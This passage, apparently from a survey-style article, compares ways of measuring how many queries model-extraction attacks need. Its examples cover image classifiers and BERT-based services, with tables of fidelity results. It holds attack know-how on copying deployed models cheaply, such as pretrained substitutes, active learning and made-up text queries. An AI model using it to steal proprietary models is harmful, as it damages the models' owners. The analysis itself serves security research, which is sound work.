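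Other advances leave the number of queries per parameter unchanged. Chen and colleagues mainly cut computing time. They processed the second layer's data in 4.2 hours, compared with an estimated 1,480 hours for the previous method, using the same number of queries. Before that, computing time was arguably a greater obstacle than the number of queries.

### Fewer queries than parameters

Attacks that train a substitute model usually use less than one query per parameter. One attack listed by Oliynyk and colleagues sent 60,000 queries to a ResNet-34 with about 21 million parameters, or 0.003 per parameter. A data-free attack on the same architecture used 20 million queries, or 0.95 per parameter. Attacks on BERT, a language model with 345 million parameters, used as few as 0.00003 queries per parameter.

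The first attacker gets only one answer for every 350 parameters, which is too few to solve for them. The substitute instead learns to imitate the target on natural images, relying heavily on its own architecture and often on pretraining. Dividing queries by the number of target parameters originally made sense because each parameter was an unknown in a system of equations, but that reason does not apply here. The parameter count might still be a rough proxy for difficulty if larger targets reliably took more queries to imitate, which would need to be tested experimentally.

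The ratio can also differ between networks that behave identically. Replacing each hidden unit in the 32-unit network from the table above with two identical ones, and halving the weights leaving them, doubles the parameter count from 25,120 to 50,240 but leaves the output unchanged for every input. An attack that imitates the network's behaviour would receive the same answers and produce the same copy, yet its ratio of queries to parameters would be half as large. An owner could therefore make a model look easier to steal, by this measure, by padding it.

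The ratio doesn't explain the results Roberts and colleagues obtained with noise images either. Their four targets shared one architecture and received the same number of queries, so the ratio was the same for all four. Yet one copy was nearly as accurate as its target, while another did little better than guessing.

The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues misstates the efficiency of an early substitute attack by Papernot and colleagues. It lists 6,400 queries, an estimated 60,000 parameters and an efficiency score of 9, but dividing queries by parameters gives 0.11. The printed score looks like the inverse, parameters per query, which is about 9.4. The error makes the attack appear to need almost as many queries per parameter as the exact recovery of a ReLU network, which took 12, when it needed about a hundred times fewer.

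### Which ratios are comparable

Oliynyk and colleagues warn against comparing efficiency scores across types of model, and consider the scores most useful for comparing variants of an attack on similar targets. They point out that an attacker might well spend ten queries per parameter on a model with 1,000 parameters, but that the same ratio would be prohibitive for a convolutional network with millions. At this ratio and Google's minimum price in 2016, the small model would cost $5 to steal, while a ResNet-34 would take 210 million queries and cost $105,000.

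The meaning of "parameter" also varies between types of model. A convolutional network applies the same few weights at many positions in an image. The first layer of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, computes 4,704 values with 156 parameters, where a fully connected layer of the same size would have 4.8 million weights. Chen and colleagues recovered LeNet-5's two convolutional layers from labels with 2.1 billion queries, and an earlier attack recovered them from numerical outputs with 164 million. The two layers have 2,572 parameters in total, so the attacks used about 810,000 and 64,000 queries per parameter. These ratios can reasonably be compared with each other, and they show that the attack using labels needed about 13 times as many queries. The difference between 64,000 and the ratio of 24 for a fully connected network mostly reflects how the weights are counted.

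Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, have no parameters in the usual sense, so the survey divides the query count by the number of leaves, the end points where a tree gives its answer. The figures that Tramèr and colleagues published for eight trees give 19 to 318 queries per leaf, or 17 to 100 if the service accepts inputs with missing values. These ranges match the survey's table but not its text, which gives 66 to 317 and 44 to 91. A leaf may encode a dozen tests, so there is no reason to treat it as equivalent to one weight.

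Outsiders often cannot compute the ratio. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that prediction services usually reveal neither a model's architecture nor its parameters. Even for published experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues often had to estimate the parameter count from the architecture's name, and for many attacks they could not give one.

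An attacker can try to infer the architecture first. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack in which Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 networks over 40 days of GPU time to learn how design choices affect a model's answers. The attack then identified individual features of digit classifiers correctly 80.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% by chance. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses exact recovery by an attacker who starts without knowing the architecture. Until such an attack succeeds, only the owner knows the parameter count, so only the owner can use the ratio to estimate how many queries a theft would take.

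## Whether larger targets take more queries

Larger networks take more queries when the attacker works out their parameters directly, as in the attack by Jagielski and colleagues. For attacks that train a substitute model, dividing the query count by the number of parameters makes sense only if larger targets also take more queries. The CIFAR-10 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that they don't.

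### Three targets, 180 attacks on each

Their smallest target, SimpleNet, is 91.76% accurate. The other two are ResNet-34 networks with about four times as many parameters. One started training from random parameters, as SimpleNet did, and is 93.61% accurate. The other started from parameters pretrained on ImageNet and is 97.14% accurate.

The researchers ran the same 180 attacks on each target, combining three substitute designs, three sources of images, five query counts from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing queries. The targets returned only labels. The SimpleNet substitute was trained from scratch, while the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 substitutes started with parameters pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows fidelity after 45,000 queries with CIFAR-10 images.

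| Substitute | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| ResNet-34 | 91.95% | 93.50% | 96.84% |

These attacks used 0.009 queries per parameter against SimpleNet and 0.002 against either ResNet-34. With about a quarter as many queries per parameter, the attacker copied the larger targets about as well using a SimpleNet substitute, and better using a pretrained one. The differences in the SimpleNet row are too small to interpret, because the researchers trained only one substitute per combination and sampling error alone is about 0.3 percentage points per score with 10,000 test images. The gap of almost five points in the bottom row is far larger than the sampling error.

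In the same data, the attack on SimpleNet with a ResNet-34 substitute passed 90% fidelity between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, at about 12,000 by interpolation. It took about 9,000 queries against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and fewer than 5,000 against the pretrained one. If the number of queries grew in proportion to parameters, the two larger targets would have needed about 50,000.

With only 1,000 queries, the target's size and accuracy made little difference to fidelity. The ResNet-34 substitute reached 80.01% fidelity on SimpleNet, 78.74% on the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and 81.79% on the pretrained ResNet-34.

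### Why accurate targets are easier to copy

Oliynyk and colleagues attribute the pattern to the targets' accuracy, since copies reproduce mistakes less reliably than correct answers. Let $a$ be the target's accuracy, $c$ the share of its correct answers that the copy repeats, and $m$ the share of its mistakes that the copy repeats. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = a\,c + (1-a)\,m.$$

To find $c$ and $m$, they measure joint accuracy, the share of test images that both models classify correctly:

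$$c=\frac{\text{joint accuracy}}{a},\qquad m=\frac{\text{fidelity}-\text{joint accuracy}}{1-a}.$$

The pretrained target and its ResNet-34 copy had a joint accuracy of 95.37%, which gives $c = 95.37/97.14 = 98.18\%$ and $m = (96.84-95.37)/(100-97.14) = 51.40\%$. The target misclassified 286 of the 10,000 test images, and the copy repeated 147 of those mistakes.

They published these shares only for target-substitute pairs with the same architecture, but the shares for mixed pairs can be calculated from their other results.

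| Substitute | Target | Accuracy of target | Correct answers copied | Mistakes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | SimpleNet | 91.76% | 98.5% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 98.2% | 51.4% |
| SimpleNet | SimpleNet | 91.76% | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| SimpleNet | ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 94.4% | 48.0% |
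| SimpleNet | ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 91.7% | 43.7% |

The top two rows are the best evidence for their account. The same substitute copied nearly the same share of each target's correct answers, and nearly the same share of its mistakes, although one target has four times as many parameters as the other. Almost all of the 1.55-point difference in fidelity comes from the larger target's higher accuracy. With the SimpleNet substitute, the pretrained target's higher accuracy did not raise fidelity, because the copy missed more of that target's correct answers.

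Mistakes are probably harder to copy because they depend more on accidents of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Any good classifier can learn what a typical frog looks like, but it is partly luck which odd-looking frogs it mistakes for birds. Jagielski and colleagues had already found that copies agree with the target most easily on images typical of their class. An accurate copy also corrects many of its target's errors.

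By this formula, fidelity exceeds the target's accuracy whenever the mistakes a copy repeats outnumber the correct answers it misses. This happened when Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers of three sizes in *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*. They had label-only access to classifiers for CIFAR-10 and SVHN house numbers, and used half of each training set as queries. The table shows their results with a pretrained ResNet-152 substitute.

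| Target's parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 fidelity | SVHN accuracy | SVHN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196,352 | 83.6% | 85.2% | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| 2.0 million | 88.2% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| 63.6 million | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.6% | 95.7% |

With the same number of queries, the attacker copied the largest target best, even though it has 324 times as many parameters as the smallest. That target was the only pretrained one and had the same architecture as the substitute, so either of these could also explain the result. The other two targets were trained from scratch, and the larger of them was still easier to copy on both datasets.

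### Pretraining on both sides

The advantage of attacking an accurate target depends on the attacker's images. Oliynyk and colleagues repeated their attacks with similar photographs from the CINIC-10 collection and with artificial images from Stable Diffusion. The table gives fidelity after 45,000 queries.

| Attacker's images | Substitute | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pretrained |
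|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 86.38% | 85.98% | 81.73% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34 | 88.49% | 90.26% | 93.25% |
| Artificial | SimpleNet | 68.35% | 68.34% | 51.01% |
| Artificial | ResNet-34 | 80.88% | 77.44% | 76.38% |

With artificial images, the SimpleNet substitute reached 51% fidelity against the pretrained ResNet-34, 17 points lower than against a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. At 1,000 queries, fidelity against the three targets had differed by at most 1.5 points, and the gap grew as the attacker sent more. The pretrained target recognised the artificial images best, with 96.78% accuracy, so poor labels can't explain the gap. Its labels may have been too predictable, because the attacker had generated each image from a prompt naming its class, and a target that nearly always returns that class adds little information.

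Even the pretrained ResNet-34 substitute did worst against the most accurate target when trained on artificial images. Accurate targets are therefore easier to copy mainly when the attacker has suitable photographs, and Oliynyk and colleagues limit their conclusion to strong attackers.

They also advise attackers to train the substitute the same way as the target, either from scratch or from pretrained parameters. Their results don't support this advice for targets trained from scratch, because pretrained substitutes beat the SimpleNet substitute against every target, including those. But SimpleNet was the only substitute without pretraining, so its small size or its design may also have held it back.

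Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) found in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* that the target's pretraining had a much larger effect. They queried each target with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and used the probabilities it returned to train a substitute, starting from a pretrained ResNet-34.

| Task | Target | Accuracy of target | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 94.6% | 88.2% |
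| CIFAR-10 | Nine layers, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% |
| German traffic signs | ResNet-34, pretrained | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| German traffic signs | Five layers, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% |

The shallower targets were much harder to copy, which contradicts the assumption behind dividing query counts by parameter count. The targets' accuracy explains only part of this, because the traffic-sign targets differ in accuracy by less than 7 points while their copies differ by 40. Atli and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. When the target and substitute both start from ImageNet parameters, they already respond to images in similar ways, which makes copying easier. *PRADA* (2018) makes the same point about attacks of this kind.

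The shared starting point probably matters most when the attacker's images differ from the target's. With CIFAR-10 images as queries, a pretrained substitute reached 93.5% fidelity on a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, even without a shared starting point.

How the attacker chooses images can matter more than which target they attack. Oliynyk and colleagues also tested active learning, which selects varied images that are hard for the current substitute to classify. With 10,000 artificial images and a ResNet-18 substitute, active learning raised fidelity by 3.3 to 5.2 points, depending on the target. Without it, fidelity differed by at most 2.8 points between targets.

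### The complexity of the substitute

Many earlier studies found that complexity matters, but they mostly varied the complexity of the substitute. *PRADA* trained handwritten-digit classifiers with one to five layers and attacked each with substitutes of all five depths, repeating every attack ten times. Substitutes with fewer layers than the target matched it markedly less well, and in some cases extra queries made them worse. Substitutes with at least as many layers almost always did well. *PRADA* suggests that a network that is too simple can't represent a complex target's boundaries between classes.

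An attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a deeper substitute, so the problem is no reason to expect a larger target to take more queries. Depth also doesn't correspond to the number of parameters. The three-layer network in this experiment has 1,090,171 parameters, more than twice as many as the five-layer network's 488,571.

Results differ on whether a substitute can be too complex. In *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), substitutes more complex than the target agreed with it less, which the researchers attributed to overfitting, where a network fits quirks of its training examples. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022), a deeper substitute was more accurate. *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices* (2024) reports that a large ResNet-101 substitute did at least as well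 as one with the target's architecture.

The amount of data may explain some of this disagreement. When Oliynyk and colleagues copied the pretrained ResNet-34, a ResNet-18 substitute had higher fidelity after 1,000 queries (82.68%, compared with 81.79% for a ResNet-34 substitute), but the ResNet-34 substitute had higher fidelity after 45,000 (96.84% compared with 95.44%). They recommend choosing a substitute to suit the attacker's data, whatever the target's size, because developers sometimes use a much larger network than a task requires, and a smaller one may then be enough to copy it.

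### Separating size from accuracy and pretraining

None of these experiments isolates the effect of size. SimpleNet and the ResNet-34 trained from scratch differ in size, design and accuracy, and the two ResNet-34 targets differ in accuracy and pretraining. Pape and colleagues' larger targets were also more accurate. A cleaner test would be to train one design at several widths, stop each network at the same accuracy, and copy each one several times.

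The main experiment also covers only one task and three targets. SimpleNet already classifies over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the extra parameters of a ResNet-34 may contribute little. On a harder task, a larger network might learn more complex boundaries between classes and take more queries to imitate. The number of parameters can't be the direct cause, though, because duplicating hidden units adds parameters without changing the network's outputs.

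The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that the queries needed for attacks of this kind grow in proportion to the target's size. When attackers queried with images from the target's own dataset and used their full budgets, fidelity stayed level or rose with the target's size. Dividing the query count by the number of parameters therefore makes a large target look much easier to steal than a small one, even when attackers copy both about equally well with the same number of queries.

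Targets of the same size and nearly the same accuracy can also differ in how easy they are to copy. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, studied adversarial training, in which a developer also trains the network on images slightly altered to fool it, so that it learns to resist them. They compared an ordinary ResNet-34 classifier of SVHN house numbers with eight adversarially trained versions. The attacker sent ImageNet photographs to each target, received probabilities and used them to train a substitute with a different architecture, VGG-16. The table gives each substitute's fidelity.

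| Target | Accuracy of target | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.14% | 57.50% | 72.01% | 84.84% |
| Adversarial training (eight versions) | 96.33–96.54% | 59.73–65.83% | 72.62–78.74% | 84.62–87.37% |

All nine targets have the same number of parameters, so the number of queries per parameter is the same within each column. After 15,000 queries, fidelity still varied by more than eight points, while the targets' accuracies differed by at most 0.4. The gap narrowed as the attacker sent more queries, and at 50,000 one adversarially trained version scored slightly below the ordinary target. Across their three datasets, Khaled and colleagues report up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity with less than three quarters of the queries.

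The copies of adversarially trained targets were also harder to fool than copies of ordinary ones. Some later attacks, such as the one in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023), are designed to copy this resistance.

Khaled and colleagues point out that adversarial training changes both the boundaries between classes and the probabilities the attacker learns from, but they did not test which change makes copying easier. The size of the training set may also matter, because the adversarially trained targets learned from the altered images as well as the originals.

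## Queries per training example

Queries per training example is the number of queries an attack uses divided by the number of examples in the target's training set:

$$\text{queries per training example} = \frac{\text{number of queries}}{\text{size of the target's training set}}$$

If a developer trained a classifier on 50,000 labelled images and an attacker sends it 10,000 queries, the ratio of queries to training examples is 0.2. A ratio below 1 means the attacker has had fewer inputs labelled than the developer trained on.

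Queries per training example is a better measure than queries per parameter for attacks that train a substitute model, because the attacker learns the task from labelled inputs, as the developer did. The comparison assumes that the size of the training set reflects how many labels the task requires.

An attacker may still hold a lot of data when the ratio is low. Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 queries, or 0.02 per training example, and Oliynyk and colleagues list the copy's accuracy as 90.63%. But the attack also learned from images that it never sent to the target.

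### The BERT experiments

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) expressed query counts relative to training-set size before that ratio had a name. Its target models were built on BERT, which Google had pretrained on a large body of text and released to the public. The target's developer trains BERT further on labelled examples of one task, and the attacker trains another copy of BERT on the target's answers.

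The attackers had no examples of the task. They queried the model with text from Wikipedia or random strings of words, roughly arranged to suit the task. For question answering, they made each question by picking random words from a passage, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark.

In the main comparison, each attack used as many queries as the target had training examples. Krishna and colleagues then varied the number from 0.1 to 10 queries per training example. The table gives the accuracy of the copies made with Wikipedia text, or, for SQuAD, their F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

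| Task | Training examples | Target | Copy, ratio 0.1 | Copy, ratio 1 | Copy, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (is a sentence positive or negative?) | 67,349 | 93.1% | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 87,599 | 90.6 | 72.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 392,702 | 85.8% | 68.0% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 9,427 | 76.1% | 62.1% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

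The ratio of queries to training examples does not correct for task difficulty, since copies made at the same ratio can fall short of their targets by very different amounts. At a ratio of 1, the SST2 copy was 1.7 points less accurate than its target, and the BoolQ copy was 9.3 points below its own. At a ratio of 0.1, the BoolQ copy did no better than always giving the more common answer, which scores 62.1%. The SST2 copy at 0.1 came closer to its target than the MNLI copy did at 10.

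Dividing the query count by the number of training examples can make two attacks look less alike than their raw query counts do. The BoolQ copy agreed with its target 84.7% of the time with 471,350 queries, a ratio of 50. The MNLI copy agreed 82.2% of the time with 392,702 queries, a ratio of 1. The two results aren't strictly equivalent, because agreement is easier to reach with BoolQ's two possible answers than with MNLI's three. But the fiftyfold gap between the ratios comes almost entirely from the small number of examples in BoolQ.

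The quality of the queries also matters. On SQuAD, random words at 10 queries per training example gave about the same F1 (85.8) as Wikipedia passages at one query per training example.

### Published values for image classifiers

Oliynyk and colleagues named the ratio the "query score" in *Attackers Can Do Better* and proposed considering the complexity of the target's task instead of the target's size. In a later review, they calculated the score for the 47 papers on image classifiers. Most attacks used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example. Data-free attacks that sent millions of queries used at least 100 per example.

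The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, because a million queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier is only 20 per training example. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists a data-free attack that reached 70.30% accuracy with 2 queries per example and access to probabilities. It also lists an attack that reached 94% by sending 3.4 million real photographs of unrelated subjects, or 68 per example.

Some published values are guesses. One paper on a data-free attack gave no query count but said the attack cost $360,000. At 2023 prices, that would pay for more than 300 million queries, or over 6,000 per training example. Because prices may have been different earlier, Oliynyk and colleagues recorded "more than 1 million" queries, or "more than 20" per training example.

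The paper's own scores leave out the 5,000 images held back for validation, even though measuring fidelity on those images required querying the target. Counting these queries would raise the score of the smallest attacks from 0.02 to 0.12.

### What millions of extra queries buy

In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues conclude from the data-free attacks that an attacker needs, on average, at least 100 queries to make up for what the target learns from a single training example. Their earlier experiments contradict this as a general rule.

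In those experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues sent 10,000 Stable Diffusion images, chosen by active learning, or 0.2 queries per training example, and received only labels in return. The copies were 76.64% accurate for the SimpleNet target, 78.51% for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and 75.39% for the pretrained ResNet-34. The table compares the 78.51% result with those of other data-free, label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

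| Queries | Per training example | Accuracy of target | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 93.61% | 78.51% |
| 1.6 million | 32 | 82.50% | 73.10% |
| 6 million | 120 | 90.71% | 29.58% |
| 8 million | 160 | 95.50% | 84.51% |
| 8 million | 160 | 95.54% | 87.93% |
| 17.6 million | 352 | 82.50% | 73.81% |
| 20 million | 400 | 95.50% | 78.72% |

The two attacks at 160 queries per example used 800 times as many queries as the first and produced copies that were 6.0 and 9.4 points more accurate. The copy made with 20 million queries was barely more accurate than the one made with 10,000. In the rows at 32 and 352, which come from the same paper and use the same target, eleven times as many queries added 0.7 points of accuracy.

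An attacker who wants 85% accuracy may still need millions of queries. Doubling the number of artificial images from 10,000 to 20,000 raised accuracy only from 78.51% to 78.91%, so more images of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. A fair comparison would count the queries each method needs to reach the same accuracy. The smaller attack needs far fewer queries to reach accuracies up to about 79%, but no one has shown that it can go much higher.

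Extra queries can also replace the knowledge that the small attack got from Stable Diffusion and ImageNet. An attacker who trains an image generator from scratch has to use queries to find out what kinds of images the target recognises.

The same experiments give an estimate of how much this head start helps. With 10,000 artificial images and no active learning, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 70% to 74% accuracy, depending on the target. SimpleNet, trained from scratch on the same number of artificial images, reached 38% to 48%. It reached about 79% with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, so its design is not the main cause of its low accuracy when trained on artificial images. All these attacks have a query score of 0.2.

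### Attackers who already hold the data

An outside attacker may not have CIFAR-10 images. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) question the common assumption that model stealing saves the attacker the cost of both collecting and labelling data. A developer pays to collect inputs, label them and train a model. An attacker whose method needs similar inputs must also collect them and train a model, so the attacker saves only the difference between the price of a human label and the price of a query.

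Invented prices can illustrate how much that difference matters. Suppose that collecting an image costs 10 cents, a human label costs 5 cents and a query costs 0.05 cents. A developer with 50,000 images pays \$7,500 for data. An attacker who collects 45,000 similar images and has the target label them pays about \$4,520, or 60% as much, and only \$22.50 of that is for queries. If a doctor must label each of the developer's images for \$5, the developer pays \$255,000 and the attacker still pays about \$4,520, less than 2% as much. The query score is 0.9 in both cases. Shafran and colleagues likewise treat medical data as an exception to their argument.

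Shafran and colleagues found that models trained on the target's answers did barely better than models trained on the true labels, in tests with 10% and 50% of the training data. An attacker who already had suitable labelled data therefore had little reason to query the target. They also found that access to data like the target's own mattered more than the method of choosing queries. This fits the CIFAR-10 experiments, where 1,000 CIFAR-10 images (0.02 queries per training example) produced a better copy than 45,000 artificial images (0.9).

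In one of the BERT experiments, Krishna and colleagues trained QANet, a question-answering network without BERT's pretraining, on the original SQuAD questions. It scored 79.6 F1 with the correct answers and 79.5 with the target model's answers. When they used Wikipedia passages and made-up questions instead, the score fell to 58.9.

However, a BERT substitute trained on made-up queries of that kind scored 86.1, so the argument has limits. When a public pretrained model already handles the language, the attacker can do without real questions and save on both collecting and labelling. Krishna and colleagues estimated that the SQuAD queries would cost \$115. Their attack had an advantage that would not carry over to every task, because SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia.

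### Training-set size is not difficulty

A more basic weakness of the query score is that dividing by training-set size barely corrects for difficulty among the datasets researchers use most. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 50,000 each, so an attack with 30,000 queries scores 0.5 against an MNIST classifier and 0.6 against a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 classifier.

The same number of queries per training example can produce better copies on some tasks than on others. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. When Jindal and colleagues attacked a classifier for each at 0.6 queries per training example, fidelity was 34 points lower on CIFAR-100. Roberts and colleagues used 10 queries per example in their noise attack on classifiers of digits, Japanese characters and clothing, and the accuracy of the copies differed by up to 21 points.

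When training sets differ in size, dividing by that size can make a harder task look easier. Of the four classifiers that Jindal and colleagues tried to copy, the one for 200 bird species was the hardest. Its training set has only about 6,000 images, so the attack scored 5 queries per training example. Dividing by training-set size therefore treats the bird task as about eight times easier than CIFAR-10. Training sets are often small because labelling them requires an expert, which has little to do with how many labels a network needs.

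Training set sizes also vary widely within one kind of task. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) uses two sentiment analysis datasets, one with 22,142 training examples and the other with 520,000. An attack with 50,000 queries would use 2.3 queries per training example against a model trained on the smaller set and 0.1 against one trained on the larger.

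For a given task, more training data may even make a classifier easier to steal. Extra examples usually make a classifier more accurate, and attackers with suitable images tend to copy more accurate targets more closely. The query score instead allows more queries for a target with a larger training set, as if the extra data made it harder to steal.

Krishna and colleagues suggest judging how complex a dataset is by the number of queries an attack needs. That may be a useful test of datasets, but it can't also be used to correct query counts for difficulty. If the query count is itself the measure of difficulty, dividing the count by difficulty always gives the same answer.

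### Redundant and uncounted examples

A training set, like a query budget, can be far larger than the task needs, because its size reflects how many examples the developer had. Krishna and colleagues trained some of their target models on a tenth of the data. Accuracy on SST2 fell only from 93.1% to 90.4%, while on BoolQ it fell from 76.1% to 63.3%, barely better than always giving the more common answer. A developer who used only a tenth of the SST2 examples would have had almost as good a model, but an attack with 67,349 queries would then have used 10 queries per training example instead of 1.

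Their figures also allow a comparison that avoids this problem. The reduced targets and the copies started from the same version of BERT, so one can compare the number of queries with the number of real examples they matched.

| Task | Trained on real examples | Trained on the target's answers | Queries per real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 90.4% with 6,735 | 90.6% with 13,470 | 2 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 84.1 with 8,760 | 83.8 with 43,800 | 5 |
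| BoolQ | 69.9% with 4,714 | 69.8% with 47,135 | 10 |
| MNLI | 81.9% with 39,270 | not reached with 3.9 million | more than 100 |

These rates depend on the attack and on the accuracy chosen. On SQuAD, matching the 89.0 F1 that came from 43,800 real examples took between 10 and 20 queries per example. The rates still separate the tasks, and they show that a query on made-up text was less useful than a real example in every case. Calculating them requires results from a series of models trained on different amounts of data, which few papers on model stealing report.

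Pretraining raises the opposite problem, because it uses training examples that nobody counts. The pretrained ResNet-34 target learned from 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and about 1.2 million ImageNet images. An attack with 45,000 queries scores 0.9 if only the CIFAR-10 images are counted and 0.036 if both sets are. Neither figure is clearly right, since the ImageNet images taught the network about images in general as well as about the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Only 7 of the 47 papers in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues state whether the target was pretrained, so readers often can't tell which training examples the score omits.

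Outsiders can seldom calculate queries per training example or queries per parameter because, according to the review, commercial services usually hide details of both the task and the model. The owner knows the number of training examples, but that number may change with every retraining, which would change the query score of an otherwise identical attack.

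## Other measures of task complexity

A good denominator would depend on how hard the target's task is to learn, regardless of how much training data the developer had. The main alternatives to training-set size are the number of classes, the size of each input, the intrinsic dimension of the data (roughly, how many independent ways the inputs vary) and the learning curve, which shows how fast a network's errors fall with more labelled examples.

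Of these measures, only the number of classes is already used in research on model stealing, where some studies base query budgets on it. The others come from research on how networks learn. Intrinsic dimension and learning curves were not tested on model stealing when they were developed as measures of difficulty, so for now the evidence has to come from stealing experiments designed for other purposes.

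### Number of classes

The number of classes has an advantage over every other denominator for query counts because customers of a service can often look it up. With more classes, the attacker has more boundaries to learn, but each label also provides more information, up to twice as much with 100 classes as with ten.

The number of queries per class does not reliably predict the quality of a copy. Jindal and colleagues used 30,000 queries on each target, which is 3,000 per class for CIFAR-10, 300 for CIFAR-100, 150 for the bird classifier and 117 for Caltech-256. Fidelity fell along with queries per class from CIFAR-10 (77%) to CIFAR-100 (43%) to the bird classifier (37%), but the Caltech-256 copy reached 61% with the fewest queries per class. Queries per class also cannot explain why Roberts and colleagues' noise attack worked well on one ten-class target and failed on another.

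A graph model classifies the points of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and each query returns the class of one point. Studies of these models tend to set query budgets as a multiple of the number of classes. *CEGA* (2025), an attack that chooses which points to query, appears to do the same. Its copies were 90.57% accurate on a network of computer scientists with 15 classes but 73.29% accurate on DBLP, a citation network with four classes. The same number of queries per class therefore doesn't make two targets equally easy to copy, although differences in the targets' own accuracy may explain part of the gap.

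An attacker may want to copy only some of a model's classes. *Special-Purpose Model Extraction Attacks* (Okada, Ishikura and colleagues, 2020) tested substitutes that copied an image classifier on a chosen subset of its classes. With the same query budget, these partial copies scored higher than copies of the whole classifier, according to a 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues.

Part of that advantage may come from an easier test, since random guessing is right 10% of the time with ten classes and 50% with two. Still, an attacker who only needs to tell cars from trucks has an easier job than one who needs to distinguish all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Any denominator based on the owner's whole task doesn't account for this difference.

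### Datasets ranked by description

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested in *ML-Doctor* whether models trained on more complex datasets are harder to steal. They trained five network designs on each of four image datasets and attacked each of the 20 target models with a substitute of the same design. The attacker queried the target with unused images from the same dataset and received probabilities.

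One study ranked four image datasets by complexity, based on descriptions of their contents. Fashion MNIST ranked as the simplest because its images are greyscale, followed by UTKFace, which has colour photographs of faces. CelebA came third because it also shows faces but has about ten times as many images, and STL10 ranked as the most complex because its classes range from cats to ships. With a ResNet-18 target, fidelity was 92.7% on Fashion MNIST and 52.4% on STL10. The table gives the results for the smallest design, which has four layers.

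| Dataset, simplest first | Classes | Queries | Accuracy of target | Fidelity of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 10 | 17,500 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| UTKFace | 4 | 5,500 | 81.8% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 8 | 50,650 | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| STL10 | 10 | 3,250 | 51.7% | 66.3% |

Liu and colleagues split each dataset into four equal parts, using one to train the target model and another to query it. Every attack therefore used one query per training example, yet fidelity varied by 27 percentage points. The number of queries doesn't explain these differences either, because the CelebA attack used nine times as many as the UTKFace attack and produced a worse copy.

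These results support the idea that the task matters, but ranking datasets by description doesn't produce a number by which to divide query counts. The ranking also uses different criteria for different pairs of datasets, since it separates Fashion MNIST from UTKFace by colour and UTKFace from CelebA by number of images. Ranking the datasets by the target models' accuracy gives the same order, so the models for simpler tasks may have been easier to steal because they made fewer mistakes.

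Liu and colleagues also point to overfitting, which they measure as the gap between a target's training and test accuracy. An overfitted target has memorised examples that the attacker lacks. But all 20 targets scored 100% on their training images, so the gap is 100% minus the test accuracy, and the comparison can't separate the effect of overfitting from that of inaccuracy. *Holistic risk assessment of inference attacks in machine learning* (2022) also reports that dataset complexity and overfitting affect attacks of this kind.

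Two further experiments changed the target's training but kept the dataset the same, so no measure of the dataset alone could predict their effects. On UTKFace and CelebA, stealing became less successful as the developer trained the target for longer, up to about 100 passes through the data. Liu and colleagues also tried a privacy method that adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. On CelebA, it lowered the target's accuracy from about 71% to 65% but raised the copy's fidelity from 80.3% to 90.3%. On STL10, it lowered both accuracy, from 52% to 35%, and fidelity, from 66.3% to 50.1%.

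### Input size and intrinsic dimension

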